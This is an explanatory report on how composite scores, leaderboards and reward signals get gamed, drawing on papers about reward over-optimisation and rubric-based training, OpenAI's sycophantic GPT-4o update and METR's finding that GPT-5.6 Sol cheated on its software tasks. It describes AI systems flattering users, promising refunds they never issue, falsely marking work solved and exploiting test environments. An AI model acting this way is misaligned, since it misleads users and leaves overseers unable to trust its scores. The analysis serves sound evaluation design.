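Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself by producing work that is harder to assess. They say they have not proved this.

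### When developers compete for rank

All four of the company's agents could pass a fixed cutpoint. If the company instead kept only the best two, an agent could enter the top two only by displacing another. Public leaderboards of AI models create the same kind of rivalry. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) describes it as a game. The benchmark designer moves first and announces how it will test the models. Each developer then chooses an amount e of benchmark-specific training, which raises its model's score v(θ, e) but leaves the model's underlying quality θ unchanged. A developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of the training.

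Chen and colleagues ask whether the developers' choices can settle into a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. Suppose the stronger of two models scores 80 and the weaker 79, each extra point takes either developer 1 unit of work, and first place is worth 6 units more than second. If neither trains for the benchmark, the weaker model's developer can take first place with just over 1 unit of work. The stronger model's developer then does slightly more work to retake the lead, and the two keep overtaking each other.

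Once the stronger model reaches 85, overtaking it would cost more than the 6 units that first place is worth, so the weaker model's developer spends nothing. The stronger model would then lead even without the 5 units its developer is spending, so that developer stops spending too. The stronger model's score drops back to 80, and the contest starts again.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version. If overtaking the next model up takes less effort than the extra reward is worth for at least one pair of neighbours in the ranking, the game has no equilibrium in which each developer settles on one level of effort. If it takes at least as much effort as the reward is worth for every pair, there is exactly one such equilibrium, in which no developer trains for the benchmark and the models rank by underlying quality.

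Two passages in the paper suggest that small differences in reward cause the instability, but the theorem implies the opposite. The abstract also states without qualification that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, although the paper does not measure what a higher rank is worth to real developers. The theorem does not rule out equilibria in which developers choose their effort at random, where the weaker model could sometimes come first.

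Chen and colleagues study a remedy called *tune-before-test*, in which the benchmark's designer trains every model on the same amount of data from the benchmark's task before scoring it. Training has diminishing returns, so after this, further points are hard to gain for every model. If another point now costs 10 units in the example, the weaker model's developer won't pursue it for a prize of 6, so the stronger model's developer has nothing to defend against.

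They tested the idea on five Qwen2.5 language models of different sizes, using size as a stand-in for quality. They trained the models on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and fitted a curve to each model's progress. If the models weren't tuned beforehand, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. If every model was first tuned for 3,000 steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 extra steps to change it. The experiment ran for only about 3,000 steps, so the larger figure depends on the fitted curves holding far beyond the data.

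The result needs several conditions:

- At equal levels of training, a better model must score higher.
- Returns to training must diminish and level off.
- It must not get easier for a weaker model to catch up as the target score rises.
- The cost of training must rise at least in proportion to its amount.
- The developers must know the quality of one another's models, although the designer doesn't.
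- The designer must tune enough that overtaking costs at least as much as it pays.

The curves for the Qwen models fit the conditions on scores, but these models come from one family and had similar earlier training. Models from rival companies may differ more. The mathematics also leaves out noise in the scores.

The company could try something similar by giving all its agents the same practice conversations before it scores them. It would need to train every agent, which may be impossible if it rents some from vendors.

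### Which developers choose to improve?

A real improvement takes some developers less work than others. If a team knew the refund system well, it might need only 1.5 units of work, instead of 4, to raise B's task success by one point. The 3 points would then take 4.5 units, which is less than the 5 units for flattery, so the team would choose the real improvement even if it cared only about the score.

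Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, build a model of contests on this difference. A contestant divides effort between creative work a, such as designing a new method for the problem, and mechanistic work b, such as trying thousands of settings of a standard tool. The expected score is

ν(a, θ) + ξ(b)

where θ is the contestant's ability. More able contestants get more from creative work, while mechanistic work brings everyone the same. The contestant's payoff is any prize plus the score itself, which helps with reputation, minus the cost of the total effort. The organiser of the contest benefits only from creative work but sees only the score.

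Some mechanistic work is normal, so Qiu and colleagues compare each contestant with the same person working without a prize. Contestants engage in *benchmark hacking* if the contest makes them do more mechanistic work but no more creative work. The model predicts that only contestants below a certain ability do this. That result is partly due to the definition, which excludes a contestant who greatly increases mechanistic work and slightly increases creative work.

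They also conclude that prizes skewed towards the top ranks produce better models and fewer hackers. They count one set of prizes as more skewed than another only if every gap between neighbouring prizes is at least as large. Prizes of 6, 4, 3 and 0 are therefore more skewed than 6, 5, 4 and 3, but they also cost the organiser less. Organisers more often want to know how to divide a fixed sum. One prize of $30,000 has a larger gap after first place than three prizes of $10,000, but a smaller gap after third place, so the theorem can't be used to choose between them.

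Chen and colleagues' theorem seems to imply the opposite, since larger gaps between ranks make developers more eager to train for the benchmark. But in *Leaderboard Incentives*, extra effort can only raise the score, so a larger prize can only encourage gaming. Qiu and colleagues' contestants can also improve quality, and the more able ones do. Whether the company should raise the stakes of its score depends on how many of its developers can respond with real improvements.

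Qiu and colleagues tested their predictions on 26 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. Most contests had 1,000 to 3,000 contestants. They estimated ability from the votes that contestants' shared notebooks received. They could not observe effort, so they treated a steady rise in a contestant's scores as a sign of creative work and erratic scores as a sign of mechanistic work. More able contestants had steadier rises and higher final scores, as they had predicted. But a patient search through settings could also produce a steady rise. The statistic they used also tends to grow with the number of submissions, which may differ between skilled and unskilled contestants.

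The evidence on prizes is weaker. In the estimates, having three prizes or fewer goes with final scores about 37 percentage points higher, which is hard to believe when most scores lie between 60% and 95%. The regression also gives each contest its own baseline, which should already absorb anything that all its contestants share, including the prizes.

A later version of the paper, retitled *Performance Manipulation*, measures effort more directly. Qiu and colleagues used a language model to label the techniques in contestants' published code across 1,355 contestant-contest pairs. The average was 13.2 mechanistic techniques and 0.9 creative ones. Experts used about 0.4 more creative techniques than other contestants in the same contest, with no clear difference in mechanistic ones. Each additional creative technique was associated with a score 0.86 percentage points higher, compared with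 0.05 for a mechanistic one. Contestants' greater use of mechanistic techniques would still make sense if each took much less work. The labels are uncertain because a stronger language model agreed with only 63% of the first model's creative labels.

The later version also covers what happens as AI tools reduce the effort needed for mechanistic work. In the model, once the tools are good enough, everyone neglects creative work and the score no longer separates able contestants from the rest. In the company's case, a tool that wrote flattering replies with almost no effort could tempt even the team that repairs refunds easily.

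### Weights that make real work pay

In the calculations for B, repairing refunds was assumed to raise only task success. Suppose a unit of work on refunds adds 0.25 points of task success, as before, and also 0.5 points of user rating, because customers get their money sooner. That unit of work then adds 0.275 points to the composite, close to the 0.3 from flattery.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies when an evaluator who sees only metrics can encourage the work it wants. The person being evaluated divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. In the main example, a teacher grades a test and homework. Students can cheat on the test or look up the homework answers, and each trick raises one grade. Studying raises both, so it can be the best use of effort even if each trick raises its own grade more than studying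 would for the same effort.

The company faces the same problem if its developers have a trick for task success too. Suppose a unit of work on having B mark conversations as solved too early adds 0.4 points to recorded task success. The composite then gains the following from one unit of each kind of work:

| Weights for task success and user rating | Repairing refunds | Flattery | False "solved" marks |
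|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 0.56 and 0.24 | 0.260 | 0.240 | 0.224 |
| 0.65 and 0.15 | 0.238 | 0.150 | 0.260 |

Repairs are the best option for developers only with the middle set of weights. Developers choose flattery if user rating has too much weight, and false marks if task success has too much. For repairs to be the best option, task success must have between 2 and about 3.3 times the weight of user rating.

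Sometimes no choice of weights favours improvement over gaming. If false marks added a full point of task success per unit of work, developers could move a unit from repairing refunds and put 0.4 of it into false marks and 0.6 into flattery. They would gain 0.4 points of task success and 0.6 points of user rating, both more than the repair would add. Any formula that gives higher scores for higher readings, including the geometric mean, would then favour gaming.

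Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this is the general obstacle. An evaluator can induce the effort it wants exactly when nobody can improve their metrics by shifting that effort into unwanted actions. Whenever the evaluator can do this, a weighted sum of the metrics is enough. So if no set of weights stops a company's agents from gaming the score, a more complicated formula won't either. The company has to change the metrics or make the tricks harder, for example by asking a sample of customers whether B solved their problem.

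They argue that keeping the formula secret is not a robust alternative, because people can work out much of it from the decisions, and insiders gain an advantage. This objection does not apply to random checks under a public rule. A score that nobody could influence would prevent gaming, but it would also remove any reason to improve.

The guarantee covers people who always want a higher score and whose options the evaluator knows. Two teams with different skills may need different weights, but the company has only one formula. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) considers people who only want to pass and may not fully understand the rule. Developers whose agent is near a cutpoint are closer to this situation.

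### When effort on the metric is improvement

A developer could object that these models classify some real work as gaming. If a metric is good, working to raise it is working on what the company wants. A company that measures task success, for example, presumably wants its developers to pursue it.

The objection is fairly strong against Wang and Huang. In their model every metric measures true quality correctly, so the gaming term g in the score equation is zero. An agent that over-invests in task success does solve more problems, and the owner's loss comes entirely from what the agent neglects. Wang and Huang call this reward hacking, but much of the rise in the score is improvement. They also accept that work on measured quality can improve unmeasured quality, as when more careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They expect this to reduce the neglect but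 not end it, because some unmeasured dimensions will have little connection to any metric.

Chen and colleagues don count any benchmark-specific training as quality. But after training on one set of Winogrande questions, the Qwen models did better on others, which is a real gain for anyone who needs a model to resolve pronouns. If the company takes its test conversations from its own customers, preparing for the test is much the same as preparing for the job. A developer who had already done that work would lose a deserved advantage if the company tuned every agent on the same conversations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tune-before-test may blur the difference between how well a model generalises and how well it adapts during the evaluation.

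The Kaggle evidence has a similar weakness. Kaggle ranks contestants on data they have not seen, so a winner's predictions are more accurate on new cases of the same kind. Qiu and colleagues say they have in mind organisers who want methods that carry over to other problems. But their original data came from contests whose sponsors usually have a particular commercial problem, and such a sponsor may be happy with mechanistic work. Their list of mechanistic techniques includes cross-validation, a standard safeguard against mistaking chance patterns for real ones.

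Kleinberg and Raghavan's model allows for the objection, since the evaluator decides which effort is desirable. They quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests want the kinds at one end of his list, where teachers work harder, work more effectively and teach more. Cheating is at the other end, with coaching and the reallocation of teaching time in between.

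For the company, then, it matters how much true quality comes with each activity's rise in the score. Suppose B's developers can also have B practise on typical customer questions, and 60% of the resulting rise carries over to real service:

| Activity | Score points per unit of work | Share that is true quality | True quality per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on typical questions | 0.50 | 60% | 0.30 |
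| Flattery | 0.30 | 0% | 0 |
| Repairing refunds | 0.275 | 100% | 0.275 |

Developers who care only about the score would choose practice, and customers would gain slightly more than from the repair, even though 40% of the rise in score doesn't benefit them. If the company banned practice as a form of gaming, these developers would turn to flattery, which still raises the score by 0.025 points more than the repair, and customers would gain nothing. To predict this, the company would need at least a rough idea of the shares in the third column.

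## What happens when systems are retrained on the score?

Agent B's composite score of 68.5 puts it in the band where the company retrains agents. Its developers could fix problems by hand or use a training program with the score as its target. The program would make any behaviour that raised the score more common, whether that was flattery or better handling of refunds.

Most of the evidence here comes from training experiments on small language models. The rest comes from one company's account of a failed product update and one outside evaluation of a leading model.

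### The loop

Retraining on a score usually means *reinforcement learning*, which works like this:

1. The composite score flags B for retraining.
2. Developers turn the metrics into a *reward*, a number that a program can calculate for every reply B writes.
3. B writes several replies to the same customer, and the program calculates the reward for each.
4. The program adjusts B so that replies with an above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely.
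5. After thousands of rounds, the company scores B again on the same metrics.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund and B writes four replies. The reward uses the company's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Reply | Recorded task success | User rating | Cheapness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues the refund and explains it plainly | 100 | 60 | 50 | 78 |
| Warmly promises a refund but never issues it | 100 | 90 | 70 | 91 |
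| Admits that it can't issue the refund | 0 | 50 | 70 | 29 |
| Misunderstands the question | 0 | 40 | 60 | 24 |

The average is 55.5, so the program makes the first two replies more likely, and it strengthens the empty promise most. If this pattern holds across many conversations, B will learn to promise refunds it doesn't issue, and its score will rise.

The second reply got full marks for task success because of a shortcut in step 2. Real outcomes and ratings arrive too slowly to grade every practice reply, so developers use a substitute, such as a *reward model* trained to predict which of two replies people would prefer, or a language model acting as a judge. The program then optimises an estimate of the metric, which is itself an estimate of quality.

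Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, measured how often a judge passes failed conversations in simulated customer service for shops and airlines. The simulator checks whether the agent really changed the booking by comparing the final database with the correct one. A small judge with generic instructions passed 17.3% of the failed conversations. With instructions developed from conversations whose outcome was known, it passed 11.5%, a difference of only three conversations. Quinn and colleagues did not train an agent against either judge. If they had, the failures that the judge passed would have earned full reward, and training would have made them more common.

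### The true score peaks and then falls

Researchers need a measure of true quality to find out when this kind of training goes wrong. The 2022 study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This reference model picked the better answer in each pair it was given, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then trained a language model to score well with one of the smaller models, the proxy, and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the reference model.

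The proxy's score kept rising, while the reference score rose, peaked and fell. This is *reward over-optimisation*, in which further training raises the reward and lowers the quality it stands for. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gain in the reference score:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before training. It is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls to zero when d is 7.4. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when d is 4.5.

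Regressional Goodhart can't by itself explain why the reference score fell, because normally distributed errors would slow the score's rise but never reverse it. Either some errors were far larger than would be likely under a normal distribution, or another variant of Goodhart's law also contributed.

The study tested a common precaution that the company could take, a penalty for moving away from the original model. It worked no better than stopping early, although the researchers suspected that other settings might change this. A larger language model reached its peak at almost the same distance from the original model as a smaller one, with a similar gap between the two scores. More data for the reward model helped, but the researchers found no simple rule for how much it helped.

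Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose such a rule. If M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

Extra training helps until K reaches roughly log M. After that, only more comparisons help, and they help slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. With a 70-billion-parameter reference model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule fitted the measured gains closely (R² of 97% to 99%). The rule predicts when extra training stops helping, but not how much harm follows, because the gain levels off instead of falling in the construction behind the theorem.

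Another remedy is to combine several reward models, since an answer that exploits an error in one may not exploit errors in the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) builds on the 2022 set-up and reports that this helps.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can find the turning point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the gap between the proxy and what the developer wants. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on how far developers optimise it. The 2022 study did predict the peaks for different sizes of reward model, but it fitted its formula to a reference score, which the company doesn't have. The argument therefore applies fairly well to the company. But the company doesn't need to know the turning point in advance if it can afford to have people or a better judge check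 B during training and can stop when the scores they give it fall.

### Each metric has its own turning point

A composite reward has several turning points, and they affect one another. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human's, and the other measured whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for human judgement, they averaged several other measures of the text's quality and variety.

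When they trained on either reward alone, this evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the value of a reward at the peak its *proxy point*. When they fitted a surface to the evaluation score across both rewards, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points. Raising one reward also changes the other, so the point at which a higher user rating stops being useful, for example, could depend on how far training has already raised task success.

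Fixed weights don't account for a metric's proxy point, beyond which a higher score no longer means a better system. With a weight of 0.3 on user rating, a rise from 60 to 65 adds as much to the composite score as one from 90 to 95, even if the second only reflects flattery. The best fixed weights also depend on how long training lasts, because longer training pushes each metric further past its proxy point.

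Moskovitz and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with targets. Training keeps the model as close as it can to the original while bringing each reward to its proxy point, and the weights change along the way:

new weight = old weight + step × (target − current value)

If the target for user rating is 78 and B is at 74, the weight on user rating rises. If B overshoots to 82, the weight falls and can become negative, in which case training pushes the rating back down. A floor would not push the rating down, because it only sets a minimum.

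Two versions of this method beat fixed weights on the evaluation score, even though the researchers used ten trial runs to choose those weights, the same number they used to find the proxy points. The version with exact targets also stayed more stable when they trained three times as long. Targets set 10% too high led to worse results, while targets set 10% too low made performance rise quickly at first but level off lower. Capping each reward within the weighted sum did less well, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

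The experiment used only two rewards and one small model. It also needed the evaluation score to find the targets, so the company would have to pay people to judge some of B's conversations before using the method.

### Training on weighted checklists

Newer experiments use a reward much closer to a composite score. Developers write a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria with a weight for each, and a judge marks every answer against it. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the highest possible total.

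In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical and scientific questions. Some runs used a weak, cheap judge, and others used a strong one. A panel of three leading models checked the results against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria with newly earned credit that all three panel members rejected.

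| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise under the weak judge may have occurred because genuine gains ran out first, so that errors made up more of the new reward. It therefore doesn't prove that the model became better at exploiting the judge. But the weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge improved until the end of training.

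A good judge did not solve the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without one. On a 1-to-7 scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. A rubric can easily list the facts an answer should mention, but not all the ways it can mislead. About 90% of this rubric's weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material.

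Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and relied on AI judges throughout. They also did not test whether rewriting the rubric would have prevented the decline. Four months later, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reported a similar reversal over three runs per method, and the researchers then varied how the criteria were combined. They trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and measured two things on medical questions. *Coverage* is the score on each question's own checklist, the kind of score that training raises. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used, for example whether an answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care. The results for the smaller model were:

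| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria in groups that must hold together | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The trained model wrote four times as much as the untrained one and often buried the important advice. The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a specific medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about one point, so the drop from the deletion was no larger than noise. To run the same check on B's reward, the company would only need to grade a few hundred edited replies.

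The remedy in the third row makes it harder for easy criteria to compensate for a difficult one. Suppose a rubric for refunds has four criteria worth 25 points each: check the customer's identity, issue the refund, apologise, and say when the money will arrive. A reply that does everything except issue the refund gets 75 points under a weighted sum. If the identity check and the refund are grouped so that they earn points only when both are done, the same reply gets 50.

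Grouping also changes which improvements training rewards most. Suppose B checks identity 95% of the time but issues the refund correctly only 20% of the time. Under the weighted sum, each extra percentage point of reliability on either criterion adds 0.25 points to the average reward. With the group, an extra percentage point on refunds adds 0.475 (50 × 0.95 ÷ 100), almost five times the 0.10 added by one on identity checks. The full method also gives each group a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. The scores for different groups are still added together, so a good result in one can make up for a failure in another.

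The researchers blame the weighted sum for the collapse, and their controls partly support this. Shortening the answers by 42% did not restore appropriateness, but grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss. However, asking the judge for one overall verdict on the whole list recovered nearly 40%, about as much as the full method. Most of the loss remained in every case, so aggregation can't be the only cause. Training the model to imitate ready-made example answers, without any reward, left appropriateness above its starting level. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it also gave the best HealthBench score of any method, 35.1. But it lowered the score on a test of medical knowledge by 5.7 points. An operator with good example conversations should probably try imitation before designing a cleverer reward.

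The damage also varied by domain. In dialogue and writing, both of the study's AI judges preferred the model trained on the weighted sum, even without seeing a rubric. In science, the judges disagreed. The company would have to test which of these cases its own agents resemble.

A rubric can also stop working as a reward because answers reach full marks. *OPD Before RL* (2026) examines a run in which all eight answers got full credit on 41.2% of the questions. Training compared each answer's score with the average for the same question, so the system could learn nothing from the rubric scores on those questions. The judge had also given some answers undeserved credit for asserting that they were correct. When the researchers graded the answers again and required supporting text, scores fell.

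The method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. Every 20 steps, the researchers also compare the training judge's marks with those of a stronger judge from another model family. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead describes a way to repair a rubric's defects before training starts.

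### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that these signals and their weights shape how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and to how recent the data was.

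OpenAI's new model was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the shift worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

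Even a small weight on the thumbs signal can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 80 and a flattering one 72, while the thumbs signal gives them 60 and 90. Training favours the candid answer on the primary signal alone, but favours the flattering one once the thumbs signal has more than about 21% of the total weight. These figures are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so how much the signal contributed to the flattery is unknown.

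Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good. In *A/B tests*, which give the new version to a small group of users and compare them with everyone else, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the test results and released the update.

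The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they appeared. Unlike the testers' impressions, they depended partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. They also measured users' preferences between pairs of answers and how much people used the product. The update had trained the model partly on thumbs feedback, so a good result on that measure was likely whether or not the answers had improved.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

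OpenAI then changed how it decides on releases. It committed to what is effectively a minimum standard for behaviour, under which problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when the A/B tests look good and the evidence is only a matter of judgement. It also started adding sycophancy tests to the release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional trial phase for some updates.

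### How should a score count cheating?

Once an operator discovers that a system cheated on part of a test, it has to decide how to score that part. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this choice in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates their *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It is not how long the model can run (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). A model with a two-hour horizon might need only minutes for a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

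METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On its standard test set-up, it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
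| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR's tasks are reliable. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting them as failures may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

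METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it relied on the long-term trend and other test results OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

The same choice could decide whether the company keeps or retrains an agent. Suppose an agent honestly solves 60 of 100 test conversations, fails 20 and cheats on 20, and has a user rating of 70 and a cheapness of 60. Its composite is 63 if the company counts the conversations with cheating as failures, 70.5 if it discards them and 73 if it counts them as successes. The company would retrain the agent under the first rule and keep it under the other two.

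If the company then retrains the agent on this score, the rule also determines what the agent learns. Suppose the company's checks catch 70% of cheating attempts, and those attempts score zero for task success. On a type of problem that the agent solves honestly only 20% of the time, cheating earns full marks 30% of the time, so training will favour it. Deducting a further 15 points for each attempt caught would remove the advantage on average. But if the checks never catch one method of cheating, that method always earns full marks, and no penalty for the others will discourage it.

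METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so visible, since this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. It credits OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions. METR might be more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because training could have taught it to evade detection. The company retraining its agent would face the same uncertainty if its checks then caught the agent cheating less often.

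## What happens close to a cutpoint?

Under the company's rule, a point matters only if it changes a decision, whereas the developers in the earlier calculations wanted as many points as their work could earn. Agent B, at 68.5, needs 1.5 more points for the company to keep it unchanged. The same 1.5 points would change nothing for agent A (73), which the company keeps anyway, or for agent C (63.5), which it would still retrain.

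People judged by a cutpoint may concentrate on cases just below it, ease off once they are past it, or retest until they pass. Where a high score brings obligations, they may stay below the cutpoint on purpose. The best evidence on concentrating on near-misses and easing off comes from American schools and the English health service. The evidence on AI systems is mainly some experiments on deliberate low scoring, and researchers disagree about what these show.

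### Where an extra point counts

The company has two cutpoints, so a small improvement would also matter for agent D (53.5). Another 1.5 points would take it to 55 and save it from retirement. If 70 were the only cutpoint, D would be 16.5 points short, and its developers would have no reason to make a small improvement.

Random error in test scores makes these edges less sharp. Suppose each listed score is the average an agent would get over many tests, and a single test score differs from that average by a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points.

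| Agent | Average score | Chance of scoring 70 or more | Chance with one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73 | 84% | 91% |
| B | 68.5 | 31% | 43% |
| C | 63.5 | 2% | 3% |
| D | 53.5 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The extra point is worth most to B. It is also worth something to A, which would otherwise fail about one test in six. At 76, A would pass 98% of the time, and its developers would have little reason to go further. But a point of true quality helps C's customers as much as B's.

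### Pupils just below the line

American schools faced a rule like this under the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law that judged them by the share of pupils who scored "proficient". A pupil who rose from far below the line to just below it added nothing to that share. Some teachers responded by concentrating on "bubble kids", those just short of proficiency.

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, looked for this pattern in Chicago's public schools, which came under the federal law in 2002 and similar district rules in 1996. They compared pupils tested under each new system with earlier pupils who took the same test when less depended on it. Under both systems, reading and maths scores rose noticeably in the middle of the achievement range but not among the weakest pupils.

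The proficiency standard varied between grades and years, and the results suggest that teachers' attention moved with it. New teaching materials that happened to suit average pupils could also have produced the gains in the middle, but it is harder to explain the shift in attention that way.

Results elsewhere did not all match Chicago's. *Status vs. Growth*, which tracked pupils in North Carolina over ten years, found little or no evidence that schools ignored pupils far below the line. Pupils below proficiency made gains, more clearly in maths than in reading. This was true both when the state judged schools by the share of pupils above the line and when it judged them by each pupil's progress.

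The height of the cutpoint may explain part of the difference. Lauen and Gaddis (2016), in *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage*, reasoned that a harder standard leaves more pupils with little chance of meeting it, which gives schools more reason to neglect them. After North Carolina raised its standard in maths in 2006 and in reading in 2008, the lowest achievers fell further behind both high achievers and pupils near grade level.

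If the company raised its upper cutpoint from 70 to 75, C would need to gain 11.5 points instead of 6.5, and A would fall just short, by 2 points. The developers would then probably shift their effort to A, the agent that already serves its customers best.

### Star ratings in the English health service

From 2001 the English health service gave each of its organisations, called trusts, a single summary score based on about 50 kinds of targets. The government published the scores as star ratings, and managers of low-scoring trusts risked their jobs. By the middle of the decade the system covered about 600 trusts. It is one of the closest precedents for governing a fleet of AI systems by one composite score. Bevan and Hood (2006) collected the evidence on its effects in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

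| Target | Reported improvement | Evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | Worst trusts rose from about 40% (1999–2000) to nearly 70% (2002–03) | A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to under 8 minutes |
| Patients spend no more than 4 hours in the emergency department | Share over 4 hours fell from 23% (2002) to 5.3% (spring 2004) | Hospitals cancelled operations during the measurement period or kept patients in ambulances outside |
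| Nobody waits more than 12 months for a planned admission | Almost nobody did in England by March 2003 | Auditors found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at 3 of 41 trusts |

The ambulance target had existed since 1996, but performance jumped only after the target became a key part of the star rating. The stakes seem to have mattered more than the target itself.

At least some of the improvement was probably real. In March 2003, England reported almost no waits of over 12 months, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. Only English managers had this reason to misreport waits, so the comparison may overstate England's lead. But the misreporting that auditors found seems too small to explain such wide gaps. Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, has no doubt that the regime reduced waiting times, which fell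 "sharply and steadily".

Patient surveys suggest that emergency departments improved less than official figures indicated. According to official figures, 139 of 158 hospital trusts saw 90% of patients within four hours in 2002/03, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. This 8-point rise is some evidence that the targets worked, but the survey figure remained far below the official one.

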